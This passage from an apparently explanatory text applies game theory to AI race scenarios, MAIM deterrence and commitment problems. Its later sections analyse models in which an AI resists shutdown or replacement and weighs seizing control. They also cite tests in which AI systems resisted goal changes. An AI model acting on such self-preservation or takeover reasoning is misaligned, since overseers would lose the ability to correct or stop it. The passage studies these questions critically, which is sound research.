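The second row is surprising because repetition makes cooperation possible in the folk theorem. One plausible reason is that Root repeats the game only after adding weapons that could decide it, so a state that waits to punish a violation may be too late. In the Rand model with interim returns, repetition can also hurt cooperation if racing yields a higher payoff than restraint in every round.

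Accumulating risk can give a state a reason to stop racing that is missing from Tan's model, where a single deployment creates all the danger and somebody is certain to make it. Suppose two racing states each add 10 percentage points to the risk of ruin. If one stops, the total falls from 20 to 10 per cent even if the other carries on. With R, the loss from ruin, at 100, that reduction is worth 10 to the state that stops. The state gives up an even chance of a win worth 10, but with a 20 per cent risk of ruin that chance was worth only 4 (0.5 × 0.8 × 10). It would therefore stop without any promise from its rival.

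The most important thing to check in a scenario about a race is whether restraint by one side can still change what the other does. If the rival's system will go live on Friday whatever the government does, Tan's comparison applies, and the government won't wait, however frightening the story makes the catastrophe. If the rival's datacentres have been idle since the government shut down its own, the prospect of catastrophe matters to the decision again, and the pause may hold. Many stories contain both situations, a few months apart. If the governments come to fear AGI only after restraint by one has stopped influencing the other, that fear can't explain a treaty.

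## Subgame perfection: threats that would not be carried out

In the treaty story, Rival warns that it will bomb Leader's datacentres if it catches Leader cheating, and Leader keeps the treaty. The bombing never happens, so the story doesn't show whether Rival would have done it. An empty threat can also pass a check for Nash equilibrium, because the analyst holds Rival's plan fixed while testing Leader's, and planning to bomb does Rival no harm as long as Leader complies.

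### Solving the treaty story

A breakout that nobody stops has a 0.8 chance of leaving Leader dominant (10 for Leader, 2 for Rival) and a 0.2 chance of loss of control (0 for both), so its expected value is 8 for Leader and 1.6 for Rival. A strike gives Leader 2 and Rival 1. The inspectors detect a breakout half the time. If Rival plans to strike when they detect one, the expected value of breaking out is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 for Leader and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3 for Rival.

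| | Rival strikes if it detects a breakout | Rival acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| Leader complies | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Leader breaks out | 5, 1.3 | 8, 1.6 |

"Comply, strike if detected" is a Nash equilibrium, so the story passes that test. Leader would get 5 instead of 6 by breaking out, and Rival gets 6 whatever it plans, because there is no breakout to detect. "Break out, acquiesce" is also an equilibrium.

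If the inspectors find a secret project, Rival gets 1 by striking and 1.6 by acquiescing, so it acquiesces. Leader can work this out before it decides, so it breaks out for 8 instead of complying for 6. The story fails because Rival's threat to strike was empty.

The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced a test for this in 1965, in a paper on competition between firms. It uses *subgames*, which are parts of the tree that could be played as games of their own. A subgame starts at a single point and contains everything that can follow, and its players all know that they have reached that point. Rival's choice after a detection starts a subgame, and the whole game is also a subgame. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the story never reaches. "Break out, acquiesce" meets this standard, but "Comply, strike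 if detected" fails it in the subgame where Rival has to choose.

Backward induction, used earlier to show why a ten-year pause unravels, also finds subgame-perfect equilibria in a tree like this one. The analyst solves the last decision, replaces it with the outcome of that choice, and then does the same for the decision before it.

Longer games have too many strategies to compare one by one, so game theorists use the *one-shot deviation test*. They change a player's move at one decision point, leave the rest of its strategy alone, and see whether its payoff from then on goes up. If no such change helps at any decision point, no more complicated change helps either. This is true of finite games where players see all earlier moves, and of repeated games where they discount future payoffs.

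Grim trigger passes the test in the yearly pause game. If nobody has raced yet, a state gains nothing by racing once, as long as the discount factor is at least 0.5. If somebody has raced, a state that paused for a year would get 1 instead of 2 and would not change what happens afterwards. The threat of an endless race is credible because racing is each state's best reply to a rival that races. Rival's threat to strike in the treaty story is not credible, because a strike would hurt Rival too.

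Suppose instead that Rival would rather fight than live under Leader's domination, so that a strike is worth 3 to it. Since 3 is more than 1.6, it will carry out the threat. If the inspectors detect a breakout with probability d, breaking out is worth

2d + 8(1 − d) = 8 − 6d

to Leader. This is less than 6 whenever d is above one third, so the treaty holds at the story's detection rate of one half. With Rival's original payoff of 1, Leader would break out even if the inspectors caught every cheat.

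### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state without AGI can't answer a rival's AGI in kind, so it needs some other threat, such as sabotaging the rival's system before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to meet any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and they think the threat of it can deter such bids. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a proposal for making the resulting stand-off safer.

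A LessWrong post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, calls the concept demonstrably false because it doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium. But the treaty story has a Nash equilibrium in which a threat of attack deters a breakout. The harder question is whether the threat would survive at the point where it falls due, when one state has begun its bid and the other must act or let it continue. Three things have to be true there:

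- The threatening state knows about the bid while it can still stop it.
- Sabotage would end the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
- The threatening state would rather bear the likely retaliation than let the project go ahead.

Deterrence can fail even when it is fairly likely that Leader is detected, that Rival acts and that the strike works. In the treaty story, suppose that a failed strike leaves Leader no worse off. Leader then complies only if the product of these three chances is more than one third. If they are 50, 80 and 80 per cent, the product is 32 per cent, and Leader breaks out.

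### Seeing the bid in time

One example Hendrycks gives of a red line is fully automated AI research carried out by thousands of AI systems. He expects the process to take months and to be visible to other states. In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which a state could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He finds the plan circular too, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they can't make a precise threat without the information that inspections would provide.

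In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold also warns of false alarms. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also make the opposite error, counting chips and datacentres correctly but missing a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that needed much less infrastructure than competing American models.

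Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections, months or years pass between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies.

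The treaty arithmetic partly supports them, because a credible threat works there even if inspectors detect only one breakout in three. False alarms are a bigger problem than missed breakouts. Suppose a strike is worth 3 to Rival whether or not the report is true, and inspectors report a breakout 5 per cent of the time when Leader is complying. Ignoring a false report keeps the pause, which is worth 6 to Rival, and ignoring a true one is worth 1.6. Rival should then strike only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that the report is true.

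But if Leader always complied, every report would be false, so Rival would never strike, and Leader would then do better by breaking out. In the only equilibrium, Leader breaks out about 18 per cent of the time and Rival strikes after about 71 per cent of reports. So inspectors who sometimes raise false alarms can't deter every breakout, even when Rival would strike if it were sure. Subgame perfection can't produce this answer by itself, because Rival doesn't know whether the report is true. Its choice therefore no longer starts a subgame, and the analyst also has to work out what Rival should believe.

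### What sabotage would achieve

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow down a determined state. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. He hasn't yet seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of Rand raised a more basic problem. A state that gives up its AI programme loses what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well risk sabotage. Suppose a strike in the treaty story merely returned Leader to the pause, with a payoff of 6. Even if Rival were certain to strike when it detected a breakout, a 50 per cent chance of detection would make breaking out worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, more than the 6 for complying. No detection rate below 100 per cent would deter Leader.

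Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would race if it expected this response. Their first point does solve the problem in the example if protecting the project lowers Leader's payoff from racing by more than 1, because Leader then complies.

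A harsher penalty would do the same. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leaves the state worse off even if the project succeeds. If sabotage can't reliably deny success, MAIM has to rely on punishment, meaning attacks on targets other than AI or a wider war. In the treaty story, Leader's payoff of 2 after a strike already includes some punishment, because Leader may end up at war. Punishment deters Leader more strongly, but it also makes Rival less willing to begin.

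Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are highly vulnerable and would take a long time to protect. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that rivals can probably see and disrupt them today, while training still needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but loose enough for rival governments to watch the project and interfere with it.

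*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient to sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war. A resilient project gives a rival less reason to attack, but it also weakens the threat behind MAIM, so a government can't fully pursue both resilience and MAIM.

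### Who would back down?

In their April 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of these: an obvious red line, visible attacks, a way to identify the attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: the ability to respond after being attacked, a response that reliably works, and weapons that nobody is likely to lose control of.

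Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM relies on a threat to act before a dangerous system exists, so it needs neither a force that survives a first strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. This resolves several items on the list, but fear of retaliation may still deter the saboteur, which is the objection that matters most for subgame perfection. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rival makes the same choice in the treaty story when it takes a payoff of 1.6 over 1.

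Untraceable sabotage would reduce the fear of retaliation, but it would also be a poor warning, because a state that doesn't know who damaged its project can't tell whose demands to meet. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to communicate discomfort, so at least some of it would have to be traceable.

History gives mixed evidence on whether states would be willing to risk war to stop a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think states would be more likely to take that risk if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself rapidly.

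Rival's payoff for striking also depends on whether Leader then chooses to hit back. Suppose a strike is worth 5 to Rival if Leader backs down and 0 if there is war. The original payoff of 1 then implies that Rival puts the chance of Leader backing down at 20 per cent. The threat becomes credible once that chance passes 32 per cent, because the expected payoff from striking is then more than 0.32 × 5 = 1.6.

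Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates something close to this chance. He breaks MAIM into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
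| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole prediction. If Rival in the treaty story thought Leader had a 60 per cent chance of backing down, a strike would be worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as Rival's payoff if the treaty holds.

Delaney notes that the third claim affects the second, because China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce response. In a game tree, the third claim has to be settled first. If Leader would certainly rather back down than fight, Rival strikes, so Leader doesn't break out. If Leader would rather fight, Rival acquiesces, and Leader does break out. Critics who say retaliation would deter sabotage are also relying on a threat, so they have to show that the leading state would carry it out after losing its project.

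Fear of losing control of AI could also make Rival willing to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies would be alarmed by a state that let AI design its own successors with little oversight. With the original strike payoff of 1, Rival prefers to strike once it thinks the chance of losing control is above 50 per cent. But if Leader agrees with that estimate, it doesn't need deterring, because it stops wanting to break out at 40 per cent. The fear helps deterrence most when Rival thinks the risk is higher than Leader does. If Leader sees a 20 per cent risk and Rival sees 60 per cent, acquiescing is worth only 0.8 to Rival, so its threat to strike is credible. Leader will then comply if it knows how frightened Rival is.

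### Making a threat credible

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that the United States must make clear that any destabilising rival project will provoke retaliation. Stating a threat openly helps if the threat is already credible and the other side doesn't know about it. But Rival would still get 1 from carrying out its threat and 1.6 from giving in. To make the threat credible, Rival has to change what it would want to do, or be able to do, once Leader breaks out. It has a good reason to try, since it gets 6 if the threat works.

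In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling called one method the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never start a war on purpose may still take a step that could lead to one by accident. Suppose Rival finds the secret project and puts its forces on alert, which creates a 40 per cent chance of war if Leader carries on. Leader can instead shut the project down and return to the pause, which is worth 6 to it. Carrying on is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, so Leader shuts the project down.

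Rival is willing to take this step even though it wouldn't order a strike. The alert lowers Rival's expected payoff only from 1.6 to 1.36 if Leader carries on, and Rival gets 6 if Leader gives way. Rival therefore gains from the gamble if it thinks the chance of Leader giving way is more than about 5 per cent. However, a misjudgement can lead to a war that neither side chose. The alert also comes too late to deter the attempt. If Leader can always return to the pause when caught, trying is worth 7, for the same reason as when a strike did no lasting harm.

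A state can also carry out a threat now, even when doing so harms it, so that others believe its later threats. In 1978 Selten showed how fragile this strategy is with the example of a chain store that has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each. The chain could start a price war in the first town to warn the competitors in the other 19. But it has nobody left to warn in the last town, so it wouldn't fight there, and by backward induction it wouldn't fight in any town. Selten called this a paradox because he didn't find it convincing as advice. In 1982 other economists showed that deterrence can survive for most of such a game if competitors even slightly suspect that the chain likes price wars.

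A successful bid for superintelligence may well be the final round of the game, because the loser might never be able to make another threat. A state would therefore have to build a reputation for carrying out its threats earlier, in smaller disputes. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, but thinks it could show its seriousness by escalating gradually. The drawback is that the state has to act over matters that may not be worth the trouble.

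A reputation for carrying out threats may not keep the peace either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between language models. When Anthropic's Claude played against itself, both sides had a record of doing what they threatened, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also highly credible, used them by turn 6 but played on for 40 turns. Such matches are weak evidence about governments, and the difference between the two suggests that credibility was not the only factor. But they illustrate how a credible threat to attack can persuade the other side to attack first.

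Delegation works by giving the decision to someone with different preferences. Rival's government could hand authority to a general who would rather fight than accept Leader's domination, and who therefore values a strike at 3. Leader has to know about the arrangement and believe that the government can't reverse it. The government is then bound by the general's judgement in every other crisis, including those where it would have preferred to wait.

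An automatic response removes the decision altogether. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. In the treaty story, an automatic strike would prevent Rival from hesitating over doubtful reports. With false alarms at 5 per cent, complying is worth 5.8 to Leader and breaking out is worth 5, so Leader complies. But a false alarm would set off an attack on a Leader that had kept the treaty, whereas under grim trigger it would only end the pause. Rendall and colleagues add that AI in charge of such decisions could overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries could manipulate it.

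Leader can use the same devices. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation against sabotage and protects its projects. If Rival sees this commitment before making its own, it will probably acquiesce. If Rival commits first and Leader sees it, Leader complies. If each commits without knowing that the other has, a single breakout leads to the war both were trying to avoid.

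## Commitment problems: promises that would later be broken

Like a threat, a promise can fail because the side that made it would rather not carry it out. Stories about AI often end with such a promise, in which the state that wins the race agrees to share the benefits with everyone else, or an AI system that could overpower humanity agrees to live alongside it. An analyst checking such an ending has to ask what the stronger side would gain by breaking its promise once nobody could punish it.

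Political scientists have studied commitment problems mostly in relation to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives essentially two reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and so disagree about how a war would turn out. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

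### A bargain that a shift in power destroys

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, such as the income from a disputed territory. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 today if it lasts forever. If the states fight, the winner keeps the whole prize forever, and the war costs each side 1. At even odds, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each. An equal split is worth 5 to each, so both prefer to split.

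Now suppose one state is in decline. It has an even chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10 per cent chance from next year on. A war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it, so from then on the rising state can keep the whole prize without provoking a war. The most that the rising state can credibly offer is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so the declining state attacks.

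The rising state would willingly promise more, since it would get 5 from a permanent equal split and 4 from a war. But next year it could stop sharing and keep everything, and the declining state knows this. Powell (2006) showed that a shift in power can make bargaining collapse this way even when both sides have complete information.

A smaller shift in power does not necessarily cause a war. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 45 per cent, a war next year would be worth 3.5 to it, so the rising state has to keep offering at least that much. Peace can then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to the declining state, slightly more than fighting now.

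| Chance of winning from next year | Value of a war next year | Best credible peace | Does the declining state attack now, for 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.5 | 4.15 | No |
| 40% | 3 | 3.7 | Yes |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The speed of the change matters too. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 per cent in steps of 5 points a year, the rising state can prevent war every year by giving it a share of the prize. That share has to be 85 per cent in the first year and half in the eighth, and after that the rising state can keep everything. The declining state ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but it never loses enough in a single year to make war worthwhile. A scenario in which AI gives one country a slowly growing lead is therefore more consistent with peace than one in which a breakthrough settles everything in a month.

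Two states could draw lots for a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as being the first to build superintelligence. In the example, the draw would be worth 5 to each state on average, compared with 4 for a war. But once the draw is over, the loser gets 0 by accepting the result and 4 by fighting. Powell argues that indivisible prizes are therefore a commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war.

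### A leader that could take everything

A story might have the United States gain decisive power from AI and then treat China generously. If American leaders would want to be generous even when nobody could stop them from taking everything, there is no commitment problem, but China still has to be confident that they feel this way. If they would be tempted to take everything, the author has to explain what holds them back.

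A state may attack a rival that would have kept its promises, because it can't be sure of that in advance. In the worked example, suppose the states are splitting the prize equally, but from next year the leader will be able to seize all of it. If the other state thinks the probability that the leader will do so is r, peace is worth 0.5 + 4.5 × (1 − r) to it, and it attacks if r is above 22 per cent.

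*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals. The paper calls using AI to destroy another country's sovereignty *trampling*, and a strategy of credibly ruling that out *restraint*. Uncertainty makes reassurance easier, because a rival will expect trampling only if it believes that AI can give a state decisive power, that the United States is on course to get that power, and that the United States would then abuse it. If the rival gives the first a 60 per cent chance, and each of the others 60 per cent if the ones before it are true, the overall risk is just under 22 per cent, and the rival in the example would not attack. At 70 per cent each, the risk is about 34 per cent and it would attack.

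A government can also pay to be believed. Patell and Guest sort such *costly signals* into four kinds.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of building a foreign base |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The expense of running that base |
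| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets left with a third party |

Their appendix contains a simple game in which the government sending the signal is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. Suppose each side would lose 3 in a war, and dominance is worth 5 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. To avoid a war, a restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 3, while an aggressive one would accept up to 8, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from whether a government accepts it. Instalment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

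Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the government will want to do later. If breaking the promise lowers the government's payoff by at least 5, even an aggressive government will keep it. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces.

The penalty for breaking the promise would have to be large. In the example with the yearly prize, a leader that shares equally gets 5 and a leader that takes everything gets 10, so the penalty has to be at least 5, which is half of everything the two states will ever have to divide. Embarrassment is unlikely to be that severe a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish anyone.

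They also worry about *type shift*, the risk that a restrained government becomes aggressive, or loses office to an aggressive one, before it gains decisive power. In their model, the rival stays peaceful only if the chance of this is at most the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If those losses are 3 and 15, the limit is 20 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the newly aggressive government would ignore the penalty. A penalty above 5 would restrain it too, so type shift is mainly a danger when the rival is relying on the character of the people in office, or when dominance is more tempting than expected.

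Some of the measures that Patell and Guest propose for the near future are fairly ordinary. The United States could appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty, require the president to consult Congress before using force, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Each would make trampling a little more awkward. Their more speculative ideas aim at penalties large enough to matter:

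- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if America attacked anyone.
- **Active shields.** Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that stop working inside another country's borders.
- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike could trigger the loss of important American assets, such as the power supply to military datacentres.

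All three have serious problems. A sum that would be painful to lose today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might be able to take its chips back by force. An active shield has to detect attacks, so its owner could try to fake one. A shield that only has to detect which country it is in would be harder to fool.

The strongest form of reassurance is what Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action taken now that makes trampling impossible later. For instance, every American AI system might be unable to design decisive weapons, or might refuse to, no matter who asked. Such a guarantee would completely reassure rivals who believed it. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and a system that only did harmless research could still make discoveries with military uses.

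They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if rivals are certain that America will gain decisive power, though many layers of policy combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. It becomes more feasible if rivals are realistically uncertain. They add that the measures need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up. That seems fair, but it means that restraint works less well the more decisive the lead looks, and is hardest in a story where everyone can see that one state is about to win.

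### Would AI shift power that far?

Fearon himself doubts that AI would destroy the balance between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack unless it could destroy all of an enemy's weapons in a first strike or had a nearly perfect defence.

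A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal, and the enemy could add decoys or hide weapons on the seabed. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon therefore sees less reason for costly or extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

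In the worked example, his claim means that the declining state's position would not collapse to 10 per cent. Nuclear weapons also make war less attractive. If war reduced the declining state's payoff by more than 4 instead of 1, fighting now would be worth less than 1, and the state would prefer to take this year's prize even if it expected nothing afterwards.

His argument is persuasive about invasion, but it doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons. A story in which the winner of the race is kind to the whole world still needs a reason for the winner to be kind to those countries. Leaders may also act on false beliefs. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, argues that stability depends less on how close AGI really is than on what decision-makers believe about it. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have the same reason to attack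 as one that was right.

### When the other side is an AI

The same models apply when the players are humans and AI systems, but it's much less clear what payoffs to give the AI. Advanced AI systems don't have a long history from which to guess at their aims, as governments do. Each of the three models below makes different assumptions about what these systems would want.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) assumes an AI that has moderate power, can plan strategically and has goals that only partly match those of humans. Under current law, the company that made such an AI would own it. If the AI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would want to replace it with one with an 80 per cent overlap. Shutdown would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it would resist, and humans would then try harder to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model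 this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means trying to disable or destroy the other side.

They think legal penalties would do little good, because the AI already expects humans to turn it off. A legal right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem either. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and it would help the AI only at humans' expense.

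Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Small contracts could work, such as one in which humans offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and billions of such deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. A contract not to destroy humanity would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it if it were broken.

The payoffs from the pause story's prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the effect. Peace is worth 3 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker. If peace also brings each side trade worth 0.2 a year, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the trade adds 2. Peace is then worth 5, while a surprise attack is still worth 4. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which peace becomes an equilibrium and a war that both sides start remains one.

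If the trade were worth less than 0.1 a year, attacking would again be better. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to sell for longer than many people expect. Even an AI that was better at everything might leave some tasks to humans to spend its own time on more valuable ones. That explains why trade might continue, but not why it would be worth more than the land, energy and computers that an AI could take by force. If humans can foresee when trade will stop protecting them, they have a reason to attack before then, like the declining state.

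Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* centers on the worry that promises would later be broken. It uses Fearon's bargaining model, with AI and humanity dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If AI has a chance p of winning a war that destroys a fraction d of the pot, its expected share from fighting is p(1 − d), and humanity's is (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer peace if a deal gives AI a share between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The paper leaves out the "1 −" at the start of the upper limit.) With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, both sides prefer peace if AI's share is between 0.4 and 0.6.

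That range can disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from a war, and no division of the pot can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely here. The sides would have no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, multiple-choice benchmark scores are a poor measure of military strength, and some people might assume they couldn't lose.

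The odds could also change quickly, since AI systems are improving and might help to improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who allow an AI to improve itself become weaker relative to it. This makes it hard for either side to compromise, because even a small concession affects the next round of bargaining. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities so that power shifts gradually instead of suddenly.

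Goldstein is also concerned that a war, once started, would have no limits. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has some to lose. AI systems may have neither, and their datacentres may be inside human cities. In his table, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits its attacks, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore show restraint if it is at least 50 per cent confident that the other will. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but it is an assurance game, because neither side would gain by breaking a limit that the other was keeping. The difficulty is finding a limit that both would recognise. He suggests creating such limits, for instance by giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

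The model applies only to an AI that values resources roughly in proportion to their amount and regards the destruction of war as a loss. An AI whose goal required nearly all the resources would place little value on half of them, and might prefer to gamble on a war.

### The confrontation model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives the AI simpler payoffs. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period that it keeps running, and nothing after humans shut it down. Its payoffs don't depend on human welfare. In each period, it faces a fixed chance of shutdown unless it has already seized control. Seizing control always succeeds, but it brings a one-off deduction from the AI's reward.

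Suppose the AI's discount factor is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent a period. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Taking over is worth 99 minus the cost, because the AI gets no reward in the first period but gets it in every later one. So it takes over if the cost is below about 49. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, takes over only if the cost is below about 3.7.

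The result depends heavily on success being guaranteed. If a failed attempt left the patient AI with nothing, it would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile, even with no separate penalty for trying. If trying reduced its payoff by 20 whether or not it succeeded, it would need at least a 71 per cent chance.

The chance of shutdown is just as important, and humans control it. Cutting it from 1 to 0.1 per cent a period reduces the loss needed to deter the AI from taking over from about 49 to 8. If humans were certain never to shut it down, cooperating would be worth 100 and taking over at most 99. A credible promise never to shut it down would therefore be enough to keep this AI peaceful, but Salib and Goldstein say humans can't make that promise credible.

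Saklakov then makes humanity a player that can either trust the AI or shut it down first. He concludes that peace is possible only if the AI's gain from conflict is negative. He is right that a positive gain rules out peace, because the AI would attack if humanity trusted it. But an AI with a gain of exactly zero gains nothing by deviating from peace, so trust is still a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one. A negative gain doesn't guarantee peace either, because the game can then be an assurance game, as Saklakov suggests.

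| Model | What the AI's payoffs depend on | What could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | Achieving goals that partly conflict with human ones | Trade worth more than the AI could gain by force |
| Goldstein | Its share of resources, some of which a war would destroy | Agreement about who would win, and slow changes in power |
| Saklakov | How long it keeps running | A low chance of shutdown, or a takeover that could easily fail |

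The evidence for any of these payoffs is limited. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals, but those tests don't show how much an AI would sacrifice to avoid a change. Saklakov relies on a theorem that almost all goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, but the theorem treats goals as if they were picked at random, and developers don't choose them that way. His aligned AI is peaceful because he gives it an enormous penalty for taking over. So if an AI in a story keeps its promises to humans, that outcome depends mostly on what the author says the AI wants, and a reader should look for that description before looking at the game.

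### Could AI make promises credible?

AI might also help to solve commitment problems, because others can read the rules a program will follow. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz explored this in 2004 with an idea he called *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the others' code and then chooses a move for its player.

Suppose two states face the one-shot prisoner's dilemma about pausing, and both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, race." The programs match, so both states pause and get 3. If one state submitted anything else, the other's program would race, and the first state would get at most 2. Neither state can gain by switching programs, so the joint pause is a Nash equilibrium, even though the states choose only once and the payoffs are the same as before.

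The program would race if the other program differed from it by even a single extra space. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will cooperate, even if it is written differently. Programs that always race are also in equilibrium with each other, so the states still have to settle on the better outcome.

A program like this could in principle have saved the bargain between the rising and declining states. The rising state could hand its armed forces to an AI that would split the prize equally forever. If the declining state could read the program and be sure that the program controlled everything that mattered, it would get 5 from peace and have no reason to attack, though several things could go wrong.

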